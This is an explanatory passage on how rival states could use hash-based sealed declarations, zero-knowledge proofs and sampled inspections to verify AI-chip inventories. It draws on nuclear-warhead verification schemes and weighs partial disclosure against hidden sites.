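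Suppose that Arvenia wants to declare its three sites to a rival. It writes an entry for each and adds a long random number that it keeps secret. It then runs the entry and the number together through the hash function. (The numbers and hashes here are invented and shortened. A real hash would typically have 64 characters.)

| Site | Secret entry | Secret random number | Hash the rival receives |
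|---|---|---|---|
| Port city | 40,000 H100s | 7193…0582 | a41f…93c0 |
| Inland valley | 25,000 Ascend 910Cs | 2260…4417 | 0d7b…e265 |
| Capital | 16 H100s and 8 Ascend 910Cs | 9035…1178 | f8c2…17aa |

Arvenia hands over only the last column. The random numbers stop the rival from working out the entries by guessing. Without them, the rival could hash every likely entry for the port city, from one H100 to 100,000, and see which result matched Arvenia's code. An ordinary computer could do this in about a second.

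A year later, the rival asks Arvenia to open the middle entry. Arvenia sends the entry and the random number, and the rival runs both through the same hash function. If the result is 0d7b…e265, the entry is the one Arvenia sealed. Inspectors then go to the valley and count the chips, while the other two entries stay secret.

Arvenia cannot change its declaration in the meantime. If it had secretly moved 5,000 Ascends and wanted to claim it had only ever declared 20,000, it would need to find a random number that made the new entry produce the old hash. That would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

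Sealing does not reveal a site that Arvenia never listed. If Arvenia had a fourth data centre with 10,000 chips but sealed entries for only the other three, all three entries would open correctly and every inspection would succeed.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) offers a partial remedy, designed for North Korea's nuclear programme. The scheme divides a map of the country into 151,200 squares, each roughly a mile across, and the state seals an entry for every square, including empty ones. The hashes of these entries are combined in pairs repeatedly until a single code represents the whole country. If satellites spot a suspicious building, the other side names its square and the state opens that entry. The entry either lists the site or shows that the state had already committed to a claim that inspectors can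 test. To find an undeclared site, someone must still suspect the right square.

Hash functions can also fail. The National Academies recommended this approach for warheads in 2005, using SHA-1 as their example. Researchers have since produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash, which is what a dishonest state would need. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two functions so that the seal holds as long as either one is secure. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) pairs an American standard with a Russian one, so neither country has to trust the other's. The United States and China could do the same with SHA-256 and the Chinese standard SM3.

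Perry and Zhukov's design gives each warhead a "passport", a chain of sealed records that grows whenever someone moves, inspects or dismantles the warhead. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, shows that each change follows the treaty's rules. For chips, such a proof could show that Arvenia's sealed entries add up to its declared total. The system's developers demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

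The warhead system depends on accurate records, and the United States and Russia already have databases that track their warheads. Neither the United States nor China is known to have a comparable database of AI chips, so each would have to compile a register before sealing it.

Checking a sample also works less well for data centres than for missiles. In the National Academies' example, a country has 500 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 100 of them. Inspecting ten missiles at random gives a 90% chance of detecting the cheating. If a country sealed entries for 50 data centres and five were false, opening ten at random would reveal a false entry only 69% of the time. Opening 20 would raise that to 93%, but the rival would then have seen two-fifths of the list.

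### Whether partial disclosure reassures anyone

Sceptics reply that a declaration weak enough to be acceptable is too weak to reassure anyone. The National Academies concede much of this. Totals are easier to falsify than itemised lists, so a process that starts with totals puts off real confidence until its last stages. The study gives a formula for how much a clean result should change a rival's mind:

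new belief = p ÷ [1 − P × (1 − p)]

Here p is how likely the rival thought the declaration was to be honest before the checks, and P is the chance that the checks would have exposed a lie. Suppose p is 50%. In the earlier example, Arvenia's national total gave the rival a 25% chance of detecting cheating. If the rival finds nothing, its confidence that the declaration is honest rises only to 57%. With a full register and inspections, where the chance of detection was 90%, it would rise to 91%.

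Supporters answer that declarations build practice and trust. The two sides would learn to define a chip and a cluster the same way, and each new figure would have to be consistent with the earlier ones. Starting early also means that a state decides whether to lie before any limit gives it much reason to. The National Academies thought that even unchecked declarations could help build confidence. If each yearly total gave the rival a separate 25% chance of catching a lie, five years without catching one would raise its belief that the declarations were honest from 50% to 81%. This estimate is optimistic, because a lie that escaped detection in the first year would probably escape it in the second.

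Sealed entries come closest to satisfying both camps, since the state commits to every detail at the start. They still leave hidden sites to satellites, sales records and informants, as every other remedy does:

| Remedy | Shows a rival what to attack | Exposes smuggled chips or a shortage | Reveals company secrets | Leaves room for hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National totals | No | Yes | Partly, where few firms own most chips | Yes |
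| Largest sites first | Mostly sites it already knows | Partly | Yes, for large firms | Yes, especially small clusters |
| Confidential exchange | Yes | Yes, to the rival | Less than publication would | Yes |
| Neutral body | Only if data leaks | Only if data leaks | Only if data leaks | Yes, without inspections |
| Sales records | Little | Yes | Yes, including customers | Less, except for smuggled chips |
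| Location checks | General area only | Possibly, if a smuggled chip answers | Little | Yes, if chips don't answer |
| Sealed entries | Only sites it opens | Only at sites it opens | Only at sites it opens | Yes, if never listed |
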